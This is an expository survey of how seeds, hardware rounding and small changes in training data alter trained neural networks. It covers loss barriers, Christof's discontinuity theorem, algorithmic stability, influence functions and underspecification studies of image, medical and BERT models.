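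Neither the distance between the ResNet-20 networks nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, contrary to what a linear approximation would suggest. The curves for nudges of different sizes were almost indistinguishable. These results need not contradict the positive Lyapunov exponents found in small networks, because those were measured over about 30 large steps of full-batch training. Rapid early growth that soon levels off could perhaps explain both findings.

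### When the outcome becomes settled

Summers and Dinneen concluded that the beginning of training is not particularly sensitive, which seems to contradict the previous finding about timing. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then let the data order or another source of randomness vary. The spread of final accuracies was nearly as large as with randomness from the start, and it shrank only gradually as they delayed the randomness further.

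Kwok and colleagues perturbed a network once and measured loss barriers, while Summers and Dinneen let randomness vary until the end of training and measured the spread of scores. Two older studies measured loss barriers under continuing randomness, which helps to separate the effect of the disturbance from that of the measurement.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) copied a network at a chosen point in training and trained the copies with different data orders and different random crops and flips. They measured how much the error rate rose along the straight line between the trained copies' weights. When they copied a 20-layer ResNet at the start of training, networks between the two trained copies did no better than guessing. When they copied it after 3 per cent of training, the rise in error almost disappeared. A 50-layer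 ResNet on ImageNet needed about 20 per cent of its training before this happened, whereas a small network for MNIST showed almost no rise even when copied at the start.

Frankle and colleagues also gave the copies a full-length run after the split and restarted the step-size schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so the shorter remaining training time did not explain the change.

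*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) used the same method and found that barriers fell close to zero for copies made after two or three epochs. The neural tangent kernel also changed rapidly in this period and more slowly afterwards. Training can therefore stay random and still stabilise early, if stability is measured by barriers, and the choice of measurement explains much of the conflict.

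Networks with no barrier between them can still make different predictions, as two minimisers of Model A do. Frankle and colleagues counted the test images that the trained copies classified differently. For unpruned networks, this count was generally similar no matter when in training they made the copies, and had no visible relation to the barriers. ResNet-20 copies made when barriers vanished still ended up separated by more than half the distance the network travelled during its whole training. Fort and colleagues found that copies made later disagreed less, but still appreciably.

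Jordan's analysis explains why accuracy would still vary under these conditions. The spread of scores depends on how many test images have an uncertain outcome, and continuing randomness can leave many outcomes uncertain even when runs stay within one region of low loss.

With continuing randomness, each new batch can push the copies apart, even late in training. After a single nudge, however, both copies receive the same batches, so only the training dynamics can enlarge the gap. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that a nudge the size of one step's random variation causes smaller barriers than randomness that continues to the end. Jordan found that single nudges led to less disagreement when they came later in training.

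| | Barriers between trained networks | Differences in predictions or scores |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness that continues to the end | Disappear for copies made early in training (Frankle and colleagues, Fort and colleagues) | Remain large even when randomness starts late (Summers and Dinneen, Frankle and colleagues), or shrink without vanishing (Fort and colleagues) |
| A single nudge | Shrink sharply within the first 0.5% of training (Kwok and colleagues) | Shrink as the nudge comes later (Jordan) |

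The region in which a run ends can therefore be settled within a few epochs, while many individual predictions remain open for much longer.

### Rounding in the hardware

Fixing every seed doesn't always make a run repeatable. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many units working in parallel, and the order in which they combine the parts can differ from run to run.

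Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003 per cent in the output of one operation in cuDNN, a library of neural network operations for Nvidia's processors. After 500 epochs, this source alone caused networks to disagree on 10.5 per cent of test images. The library has a repeatable mode, but it slowed the operations by about 15 per cent. Jordan found that changing only the numerical precision of the first training step, for example from 32 to 16 bits, had an effect similar to slightly changing a weight.

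In two recent studies of language models, repeating a run with the same seed changed the results much less than changing the seed did. *GSLM2* (2026), which studies spoken language models, compares eight runs that share a seed with runs that have different seeds. On every measure, the variance between the repeats was less than a tenth of the variance between seeds. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) reports perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, for a text model with 79 million weights. Two runs with the same seed reached 39.50 and 39.54, while the residual standard deviation between seeds was 2.25.

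This evidence is limited because one study repeated its runs in only one configuration and the other repeated only one run. If the difference from the image classifiers is real, the length of training may explain it. Language models are often trained on most of their text only once, whereas Summers and Dinneen trained their networks on each image 500 times. A rounding difference may have too little time to have its full effect, as in Jordan's short runs, but a new seed changes the starting weights and the order of the text from the first step.

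### Repeated training of language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic public evidence on seeds in pretraining. It extended an existing family of open language models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed determined the starting weights and how the software packed and ordered the text. All 50 runs used the same collection of English documents and lasted 143,000 steps.

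Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely consistent between seeds, but individual answers were much less so. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between models of the same size with different seeds, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models would agree on 25 per cent of questions by chance, this corresponds to agreement on 62.5 per cent. Larger differences in answers than in scores are what Jordan found in image classifiers as well.

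Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, before the models had learned much, and then fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models at first chose the same wrong answers, so high agreement can reflect a crude bias that the models share.

Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, went clearly wrong, with sudden spikes in training loss and unusually low final accuracy. Statistics of their weights, such as the spread of the singular values, departed from the usual sequence long before the scores fell. This did not provide a practical early warning, because a reliable forecast of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. Ten runs at each size are too few to tell whether such failures become more common as models grow.

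Studies from 2026 have repeated pretraining mainly to check whether a new method helps. *ReScraper* (2026), which proposes a way to clean web pages for training, compares two collections of text by training a model with 400 million weights on each, using five seeds per collection. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, each with a standard deviation of about 0.004. Every run on the better collection beat every run on the other, so one run of each would have ranked them correctly. But an improvement of 0.003 could easily be due to the choice of seed.

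*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares two kinds of model with 3 billion weights, one trained on artificial sequences of symbols before text and the other trained only on text, using three seeds for each. The main benefit of the artificial sequences appeared in all three seeds at about the same size. A smaller effect, on how well the models reproduced earlier text word for word, appeared in two seeds and reversed in the third. The study attributes the stability of the main result partly to large batches, which make each gradient less random. Three seeds are too few to reveal failures as rare as the two in *PolyPythias*.

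*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work which found that trained language models can retain identifiable traces of their seed.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own actions, so a small change in its behaviour also changes the data it learns from next. Summers and Dinneen cite work from 2017 and 2018 that treated randomness as a serious obstacle to reproducing results in that field. Their own experiments covered only supervised learning, in which the training data stay fixed, so they did not measure the effect of randomness in reinforcement learning.

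*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measures the spread of fine-tuning results when only the seed changes, which it calls the noise floor. The seed set the starting values of a small group of added weights and the order of the data. The benchmark was fixed, and the model always chose its most probable next word, so the spread came from training. It was roughly twice the usual error bar, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions. Independent errors can't produce a spread larger than that error bar, because their variance is greatest when every question has the same chance of being answered correctly. Jordan's explanation for image classifiers is therefore not enough here, and the fine-tuned models probably differed in real quality.

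## How the solution depends on the training data

The experiments on seeds, single bits and rounding kept the training data fixed, but data vary too. Labels contain mistakes, and two teams that collect examples for the same task end up with different datasets. Small changes in the data can have large effects because the problem is badly conditioned or because the best fit changes discontinuously with the data. The remedies for bad conditioning don't always remove a discontinuity.

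### A badly conditioned regression

Suppose a linear model returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has two training examples, the input (1, 0) with label 1 and the input (0, 0.001) with label 0.01. The exact fit is w₁ = 1, w₂ = 10. If a measurement error changes the second label to −0.01, the exact fit has w₂ = −10. A change of 0.02 in one label therefore moves the prediction on (0, 1) by 20. The problem is well-posed, because w₂ is always 1,000 times the second label and so depends on it continuously, but the factor of 1,000 makes it badly conditioned.

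Tikhonov regularisation adds a penalty on the squared size of the solution, as weight decay does for a network. If the squared-error loss gets the extra term (0.01/2)w₂² and the second label is y, the minimiser has

w₂ = 0.001y/(0.001² + 0.01),

which is about 0.001 for y = 0.01.

Early stopping has a similar effect without a penalty. Gradient flow from zero gives w₂(t) = 1,000y(1 − e^(−t/1,000,000)), so w₂ takes millions of units of time to get near 10. At time 1,000, w₂ is about 0.01, although w₁ settled long before.

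| Method | w₂ for label 0.01 | w₂ for label −0.01 | Change in w₂ per unit of label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 10 | −10 | 1,000 |
| Penalty (0.01/2)w₂² | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.1 |
| Stopping at time 1,000 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1 |

If the second input is (0, s), the exact fit multiplies label errors by 1/s, which grows without limit as s shrinks toward 0. With a penalty of strength λ, the factor is s/(s² + λ), which is at most 1/(2√λ). Stopping training at time t gives a factor of (1 − e^(−s²t))/s, which is at most about 0.64√t. For λ = 0.01 and t = 1,000, these bounds are 5 and about 20. The two methods roughly agree when λ = 1/t, so in this example a penalty of strength 0.001 would also give w₂ ≈ 0.01.

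Both methods gain this stability by introducing a systematic error. If the label 0.01 is accurate, the right prediction on (0, 1) is 10, and the regularised models fall short by almost that much. A much weaker penalty, with λ = 0.000001, gives w₂ = 5 but multiplies label errors by 500. The right compromise depends on how accurate the labels are, and the two examples contain no information about that. With early stopping, the result also depends on the starting weights. From w₂ = 3, gradient flow reaches only about 3.007 by time 1,000.

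### A jump with one neuron

Even with a single ReLU neuron, the solution can depend discontinuously on the training data. Suppose the model a·max(wx, 0) is trained with squared error on the inputs 1 and −1. Its outputs on the two inputs are (aw, 0) if w is positive and (0, a|w|) if w is negative. The attainable pairs of outputs therefore form the two coordinate axes of a plane, and the best fit is the point on these axes nearest to the pair of labels.

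| Labels | Best outputs | Best function | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1) | (1.01, 0) | 1.01·max(x, 0) | 2.02 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | max(x, 0) or max(−x, 0) | 2 or 0 |
| (1, 1.01) | (0, 1.01) | 1.01·max(−x, 0) | 0 |

The switch still happens if we replace 0.01 with any smaller positive number. The lowest loss is exactly 0.5 for all three pairs of labels, so comparing these losses does not reveal the switch.

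A linear model can't behave like this, however badly conditioned it is. The outputs it can produce form a flat subspace, and if two sets of labels are a distance δ apart, their nearest points in that subspace are at most δ apart. In the regression above, w₂ moved by 20 but the fitted outputs moved by only 0.02.

### Christof's theorem

Christof proved that such jumps occur for a wide class of models trained with squared error. The theorem has two hypotheses, both about the lists of outputs that the model can produce on a fixed set of training inputs:

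- If the model can produce a list of outputs, it can also produce every positive multiple of that list.
- For every list of labels except all zeros, some setting of the weights has a lower error than the outputs 0, 0, …, 0.

Networks meet the scaling condition because multiplying the last layer's weights by a number multiplies the outputs by the same number. They also meet the other condition, which linear models with fewer weights than labels do not. For such a linear model, some non-zero sets of labels are perpendicular to every output it can produce, so no output fits them better than all zeros. A network can produce a narrow bump that is non-zero at just one training input, which reduces the error there however many examples there are. Christof's proof requires the training inputs to all be different, and it covers ReLU networks with at least four neurons in the first hidden layer and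 two in each later one, and sigmoid or tanh networks with at least two in the first.

The jumps also require unrealisable labels, meaning labels that the network can't match arbitrarily closely. If such labels exist, some labels have more than one list of best outputs, and arbitrarily small changes to those labels switch the best fit from one list to another.

The proof starts with a list of labels y that has length 1 and is as hard to fit as possible. Let Θ be its squared distance from the nearest attainable outputs. Christof shows that (1 − Θ)y is a weighted average of the best outputs for y. If there were only one list of best outputs, it would equal (1 − Θ)y, and the network could match y by scaling up that output, which contradicts the choice of y. So there are at least two such lists, and moving the labels slightly towards one of them makes it the only best one. For the single neuron,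 the hardest labels lie along the direction (1, 1) and Θ is ½. The best outputs for the labels (1, 1) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their midpoint (½, ½) is 1 − Θ times the labels.

The argument also gives the size of the jump. With N training outputs and labels of length ℓ in the hardest direction, it is at least

ℓ·√(2NΘ(1 − Θ)/(N − 1)).

For the neuron with labels (1, 1), the guaranteed jump equals √2, the distance between the two best outputs. With many outputs and Θ = 0.01, it is about 0.14ℓ, so it becomes small for a network that can fit nearly anything. Christof states that jumps can be arbitrarily large, but this relies on making the labels larger too.

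The theorem does not establish how often real labels lie near a jump. The set of labels with more than one list of best outputs always has volume zero. For the neuron, this set consists of the two diagonal lines where |y₁| = |y₂|. Random labels almost never fall exactly on these lines, but they can fall close enough that a small error moves them across one.

The same ill-posedness appears when the inputs fill a region rather than a finite list. Christof and Kowalczyk (2023), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, measured error by the integral of |f − g|^p with p strictly between 1 and infinity, which includes squared error. They proved that finding the best approximation is ill-posed for every network of fixed size that can't approximate all functions under this error measure, whatever the widths of its layers.

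### What extra neurons and weight decay remove

A second neuron removes the jump in the example. The model a₁·max(w₁x, 0) + a₂·max(w₂x, 0) can match any labels y₁ and y₂, and the only function that does so is y₁·max(x, 0) + y₂·max(−x, 0), which changes continuously with the labels. More generally, when a network can fit all labels, the best outputs on the training data are the labels themselves, so these outputs also change continuously with the labels. Christof suggests that this may partly explain why overparameterised networks are easier to train. The outputs on other inputs may still jump.

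The best weights can still jump when a label changes slightly. With labels (1, 0), one exact fit is w₁ = w₂ = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = ½, where both neurons are active only at the input 1. If the second label becomes 0.01, an exact fit needs a neuron that is active at −1, so w₁ or w₂ must change sign and no exact fit is near the old weights. Gradient descent from the old weights stays at a loss of 0.00005, because both neurons output zero at −1 and small changes in their weights don't alter that.

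This loss is tiny, but local minima of the same kind can be much worse. Christof and Kowalczyk considered networks with at least two neurons in every hidden layer and an activation function, such as ReLU, whose graph contains a sloping straight segment. If such a network has m weights and d inputs and the target isn't affine, the local minima at which its loss is no lower than that of the best affine function form a set of dimension at least m − d − 1. For the earlier network with 10 inputs and 721 weights, the dimension is at least 710.

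Weight decay guarantees that a best set of weights exists, but it doesn't always make the solution depend continuously on the data. For the single neuron with labels (1, 1) and the penalty (0.1/2)(a² + w²), the outputs (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are equally good. With labels (1.01, 1), only the first output is nonzero at the optimum, and with labels (1, 1.01), only the second is. A penalty strength above 1.01 removes the jump between these labels, but only because the best output is then zero for both.

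Christof proved a general version for networks with twice-differentiable activation functions. For uncountably many penalty strengths, there are labels at which the penalised problem has several solutions and its solution set jumps. The proof starts with labels for which zero weights are best, then changes the labels gradually until a distant setting of the weights is equally good. The theorem requires more than ½(d + 1)(d + 2) training examples, where d is the number of input components. This is a mild condition for 10 components, where it means more than 66 examples. MNIST digits have 784 pixels, so the theorem would require more than 308,505 examples, but the training set has only 60,000. The theorem is therefore most relevant to problems with few input components and many examples.

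### Algorithmic stability

Learning theorists usually consider a smaller change to the data, the removal or replacement of one example, and measure its effect on the loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, call a procedure uniformly stable with constant b if removing any example from any training set changes the trained model's loss on any example by at most b. Replacing an example then changes the loss by at most 2b. This kind of property is called algorithmic stability, and it is most useful when b shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

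Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that many methods with a penalty are stable, and Rakhlin, in *Lecture 07*, gives the rate 1/n for Tikhonov regularisation. The reason is simple if the loss on each example is convex in the weights and changes by at most G times any change in the weights. Let w and w′ be the minimisers of the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖² for two training sets that differ in one example. Because of the penalty, each objective is higher at the other's minimiser by at least (λ/2)‖w − w′‖². But the two objectives differ in only one example, which has weight 1/n, so the two rises add up to at most (2G/n)‖w − w′‖. It follows that

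‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2G/(λn),

and the loss on any example changes by at most 2G²/(λn). With G = 1, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, this is 0.02. The argument breaks down for the ReLU neuron because its loss isn't convex in the weights.

Stability limits overfitting, the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on new data. Suppose a fresh example from the same distribution replaces one of the training examples. On average, the loss on the fresh example equals the training loss for a model trained with it, and the loss on new data for a model trained without it. The two training sets differ in only one example, so stability bounds the expected gap between these losses. This argument doesn't depend on how many functions the model could represent, which makes it attractive for overparameterised networks.

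Mukherjee, Niyogi, Poggio and Rifkin proved a partial converse in 2006. They showed that a method that minimises the training loss is consistent if and only if it satisfies a weaker, average form of stability. Consistency means that, as the amount of training data grows, the loss on new data approaches the lowest value the family of models can reach.

### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

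In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer bounded the stability of stochastic gradient descent that uses one example per step. Their definition of stability compares losses averaged over the procedure's random choices. For the convex case, they assumed that the loss on each example is convex and changes by at most L times the change in the weights, that its gradient changes by at most β times the change in the weights, and that no step size exceeds 2/β.

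They follow two runs on training sets that differ in one example. A step on a shared example can't widen the gap between the runs. A step on the replaced example has probability 1/n and widens the gap by at most 2ηL, where η is the step size. Adding this up over all the steps bounds the change in loss by

(2L²/n)·Σηₜ.

With L = 1, a constant step size of 0.01 and ten passes through the data, the bound is 0.2 for any number of examples. It shrinks as the number of examples grows only if the step sizes or the number of passes shrink too. For strongly convex losses, such as a convex loss with weight decay, training remains stable however long it runs.

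Networks have non-convex losses, so a step on a shared example can widen an existing gap by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ. With constant steps, this allows exponential growth. Hardt, Recht and Singer therefore shrink the step size over time and use the fact that a run usually takes many steps to reach the replaced example. If the step size at step t is c/t, a gap that opens at step t₀ grows by a factor of at most about (T/t₀)^(βc) by step T. The probability that the run has used the replaced example by step t₀ is at most t₀/n. Choosing t₀ to balance these two effects gives a bound of order T^(βc/(1+βc))/n for a loss between 0 and 1.

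For 10,000 examples and a million steps, the bound is about 0.1 when βc = 1, ignoring constant factors. When βc = 10 it is about 28, which is too large to restrict a loss that can't exceed 1. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured curvature above 2,000 in an image classifier. Keeping βc below 1 there would require c to be below 1/2,000, so the step size would be under one in two million by step 1,000. With ReLU, no β exists because the gradient can jump. The theorem supports the idea that shorter training gives more stable results, but it doesn't give useful numbers for most real networks.

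Part of the weakness is that uniform stability has to hold for even the worst possible training set. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that uniform stability ignores the distribution of the data, and uses a less restrictive definition that can give stronger guarantees when the data is easier.

### Stable losses with unstable models

A stable loss doesn't imply stable weights, since in Model B the weights can move along the hyperbola uv = 1 without changing the loss. It doesn't always imply stable predictions either. Suppose Model A draws its starting weight w₂ from a standard normal distribution. The average loss on the input (0, 1) is then the same whatever label the training example has, because the data never affect w₂. By Hardt, Recht and Singer's definition, the procedure is perfectly stable on that input, even though each seed gives a different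 prediction.

Bousquet and Elisseeff also discuss a weaker notion, error stability, which compares only the average loss over new examples. Two classifiers with equal error rates satisfy it perfectly even if they misclassify different images. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, changing a single bit in the weights led to networks with nearly equal error rates that misclassified different images. Replacing one training example also changes the weights slightly, and this change presumably grows during training in the same way.

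Individual predictions are stable under stronger assumptions, namely that the training procedure has no randomness and its squared-error loss is stable for every possible label. These assumptions suffice because ½(f − y)² can change little for every y only if the prediction f changes little.

### Influence functions

Stability bounds don't show which training examples affect the solution most. Retraining without each example in turn would show this, but it takes one training run per example. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that machine-learning researchers took up in 2017, use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing each example.

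Let J be the average loss, θ* its minimiser and ℓ the loss on one example. If one reduces the weight of that example by ε, the new minimiser θ(ε) satisfies ∇J(θ(ε)) = ε∇ℓ(θ(ε)). Differentiating at ε = 0 gives

dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*),

where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ*. Multiplying by 1/n estimates the effect of removing the example completely.

The formula needs an invertible Hessian, and Model A doesn't have one. Its Hessian has entries 1 and 0 on the diagonal, and the 0 is there because the loss doesn't depend on w₂. Adding an example with input (0, 1) and label 5, however small its positive weight, makes (1, 5) the only exact fit, whereas before w₂ could have any value. The set of best weights changes abruptly from a line to a single point, so there is no derivative to calculate. *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes the same point about overparameterised networks,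 and adds that training usually stops before reaching an optimum, at a point where the Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues.

The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI. The Gauss–Newton matrix G is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in the weights, so it has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs. Adding the damping term λI makes all the eigenvalues positive. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used this method on language models with up to 52 billion weights. In Model A with w₂ = 0.3 and λ = 0.01, giving the new example a weight of 0.001 moves w₂ by an estimated 0.47, but w₂ must move by 4.7 to reach the new exact fit. The estimate is finite but depends on the choice of λ.

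Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated what the damped estimates approximate. They removed a random training example, repeated this 20 times, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with the results of three calculations. Cold-start retraining begins again from the original starting weights, and warm-start retraining continues from the trained weights θₛ. The third calculation, which they named the proximal Bregman response function, minimises

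D(θ, θₛ) − εℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where D measures how far the outputs on the training data have moved from those of the trained model. For squared error, D is half the average squared change. When ε = 0, the trained weights are the only minimiser, even if training stopped early. The distance penalty therefore restores uniqueness just as Tikhonov regularisation does.

| Network trained on MNIST | Correlation with cold-start retraining | With warm-start retraining | With the proximal response |
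|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only twenty removals, the individual correlations are imprecise. Agreement with the proximal response is also weaker for the ranking of examples, at 0.52 for LeNet. The columns still differ clearly. For logistic regression with weight decay, which has a unique solution, influence functions matched retraining well.

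In the badly conditioned regression, the questions have different answers even without randomness. At the exact fit (1, 10), both examples have zero gradient, so the formula predicts that removing the second example changes nothing. Warm-start retraining gives the same result, because the weights still fit the first example. Retraining from zero gives w₂ = 0, and the prediction on (0, 1) falls from 10 to 0. Any positive weight on the second example, however small, would eventually bring w₂ back to 10, so only complete removal has an effect, which a derivative with respect to that weight does not capture.

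Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal response, which is not the quantity people usually have in mind. The proximal response is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, one of the main uses of influence functions. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) estimates the influence of groups of examples and judges its estimates against the proximal response. Close agreement with the proximal response doesn't show what a model trained from scratch without the group would do.

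### Predicting the distribution of trained models

Changing only the seed changes the trained model, so retraining once is a poor test of a prediction about the effect of removing data. Suppose removing an example shifts the average prediction by one hundredth of the standard deviation between runs. For that shift to equal two standard errors, we would need about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that influence functions agree poorly with retraining after single removals because of this noise, not because of a basic defect. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since the regression example has none, but it makes the usual comparison much less informative.

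One proposed method aims to predict how removing data changes the whole distribution of trained models, measured by the change in the average prediction, the change in its variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the distributions with and without the data. In a small regression task, the example whose removal shifted the average most did not have the largest effect on the distribution. Removing a different example changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. On MNIST, the method identified examples whose removal would reduce the variance, and retraining confirmed the prediction. Someone who wants repeatable results could use such a method to decide which data to leave out.

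One way to make these predictions is to differentiate through the training run itself. If r is the sensitivity of the weights to reducing the example's weight, each step updates it by

r(next) = (I − ηHₜ)r + ηgₜ,

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the current batch and gₜ is the example's contribution to the batch gradient, which is zero if the batch doesn't contain it. The factor I − ηHₜ also governs the gap between two nearby runs, so the sensitivity can grow very large when training amplifies small differences.

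Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, in long runs, this sensitivity approaches the influence-function formula with H⁻¹ replaced by a pseudoinverse that ignores flat directions. The remaining component lies along the flat directions, depends on the history of the run and may never settle. The theorem doesn't require a convex loss or a unique minimiser, but it does require shrinking step sizes, fast convergence of gradient flow near the minima, and an example whose gradient has no component along flat directions. The example with input (0, 1) that caused problems for Model A violates this last condition. In an experiment on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90 per cent late in training, and the flat component hardly affected the predictions.

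*MAGIC* (2025) instead predicts how one particular trained model would have changed with different data. It argues that no method can attribute the variation between seeds to the data, and notes that averaging accurate single-model predictions over many seeds would also predict the average behaviour of new runs. Predicting the change in a single model is more useful for someone investigating a model already in use, but where a tiny change in the weights leads to a different model, a derivative for one run may hold only for extremely small changes in the data.

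*f-INE* (2025) measures a training example's influence with a statistical test of whether two distributions differ, one computed with the example and one without it, and reports much more consistent scores across runs than earlier methods. To check such scores, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates the noise of retraining from the noise of the attribution method. It points out that all test questions put to one retrained model share the same training noise, so adding questions does not replace adding retraining runs.

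These methods assume a fixed training set. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers learners whose behaviour affects the data they receive later, as in reinforcement learning. Removing one early experience can then change all the later data, and a calculation on the recorded data omits that effect.

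## Models that pass the same tests and behave differently

Adding one example to Model A's training set reduces the best weights from a line to a single point if the example's second component is non-zero. If the correct output is always x₁, for instance, the input (1, 1) has label 1, which requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. The existing examples already require w₁ = 1, so w₂ must be 0. Examples whose second component is zero constrain only w₁, so even a million of them leave w₂ at its starting value.

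### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that underspecification is a key reason why models fail in use. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. It may then return an unsuitable model even if others would have worked.

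Underspecification differs from overfitting because underspecified models pass an ordinary held-out test, which would expose overfitting. It also differs from harmless symmetry, as in Model B, where it doesn't matter which exact fit training returns.

A mismatch between training and deployment data can also cause failures without underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink helped predict the label, so the most accurate model for those images had to use it, and every well-trained copy would share the defect. Underspecification makes some copies fail and not others, so the researchers looked for variation between otherwise identical runs.

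The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. The values β = 0.2, D = 10 and β = 0.6, D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. But with the first pair about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second about 1.5 per cent. More early case counts would not show which forecast is right. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the starting value of D determined which forecast it gave.

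They also analysed networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at random values. As the network, the data and the input dimension grow in proportion, two networks with different random weights have indistinguishable errors on ordinary data. But a small fixed shift of the inputs, chosen for either network, can roughly triple that network's error while hardly affecting the other's.

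### Image and medical classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in practical systems by training each model several times, changing only the seed or another minor detail. They checked that the ordinary test scores were nearly equal, then ran stress tests, each of which probes a property that an application needs.

One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier. The BiT copies shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. The table gives each model's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

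| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy on pixelated images is about 20 times the spread on ordinary ones. The limited number of test images, which Jordan argues causes most variation in test accuracy, can't explain this. With 50,000 images and an average accuracy of 19.7 per cent, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, and the measured value is 2.4. The copies therefore really differed in how well they handled pixelation. Their scores on ordinary images were a poor guide to which copies would do well, since they correlated only weakly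 with scores on the corrupted images.

The results on ObjectNet were less dramatic. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of accuracy was about twice as large as on ordinary images, and for BiT it was about five times as large. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies also disagreed more often, on 51 per cent of ObjectNet images compared with 24.5 per cent of ordinary images from the same classes.

The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested the copies on images from five types of camera, one of which was absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, even after allowing for the new camera's smaller sample of 287 images. Two copies' predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on the four familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability on the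 fifth.

The evidence was weaker for a classifier of skin conditions. Accuracy on one common skin type varied among the ten copies more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03), but the variation on another was consistent with chance (p = 0.29). D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

They also studied 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. On a standard measure of precision and recall, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between models. After these changes, two models that differed only in their seed mostly reversed their decisions for different patients or at different times.

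### One hundred fine-tuned BERT models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final classifier. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and on average, a pair of models gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples.

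The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks whether the same words appear will predict that it does. On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

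One weakness, however, was common to all 100 models. On a related kind of pair, with sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", every model scored between 0 and 4 per cent, so training had given them all the same bias.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues found that models that handled word order fairly well and models that relied on the shortcut lay in separate regions of low loss. The loss barriers between these regions matched a difference in behaviour, whereas loss barriers between image classifiers poorly predicted how often they disagreed on ordinary test images.

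D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five pretraining runs of a larger BERT and 20 fine-tuning runs from each. The pretraining seed also affected the stress-test results, so some of the differences were present before fine-tuning. They also measured how closely the models' judgements of sentence similarity followed the proportion of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models with similar scores on the main task.

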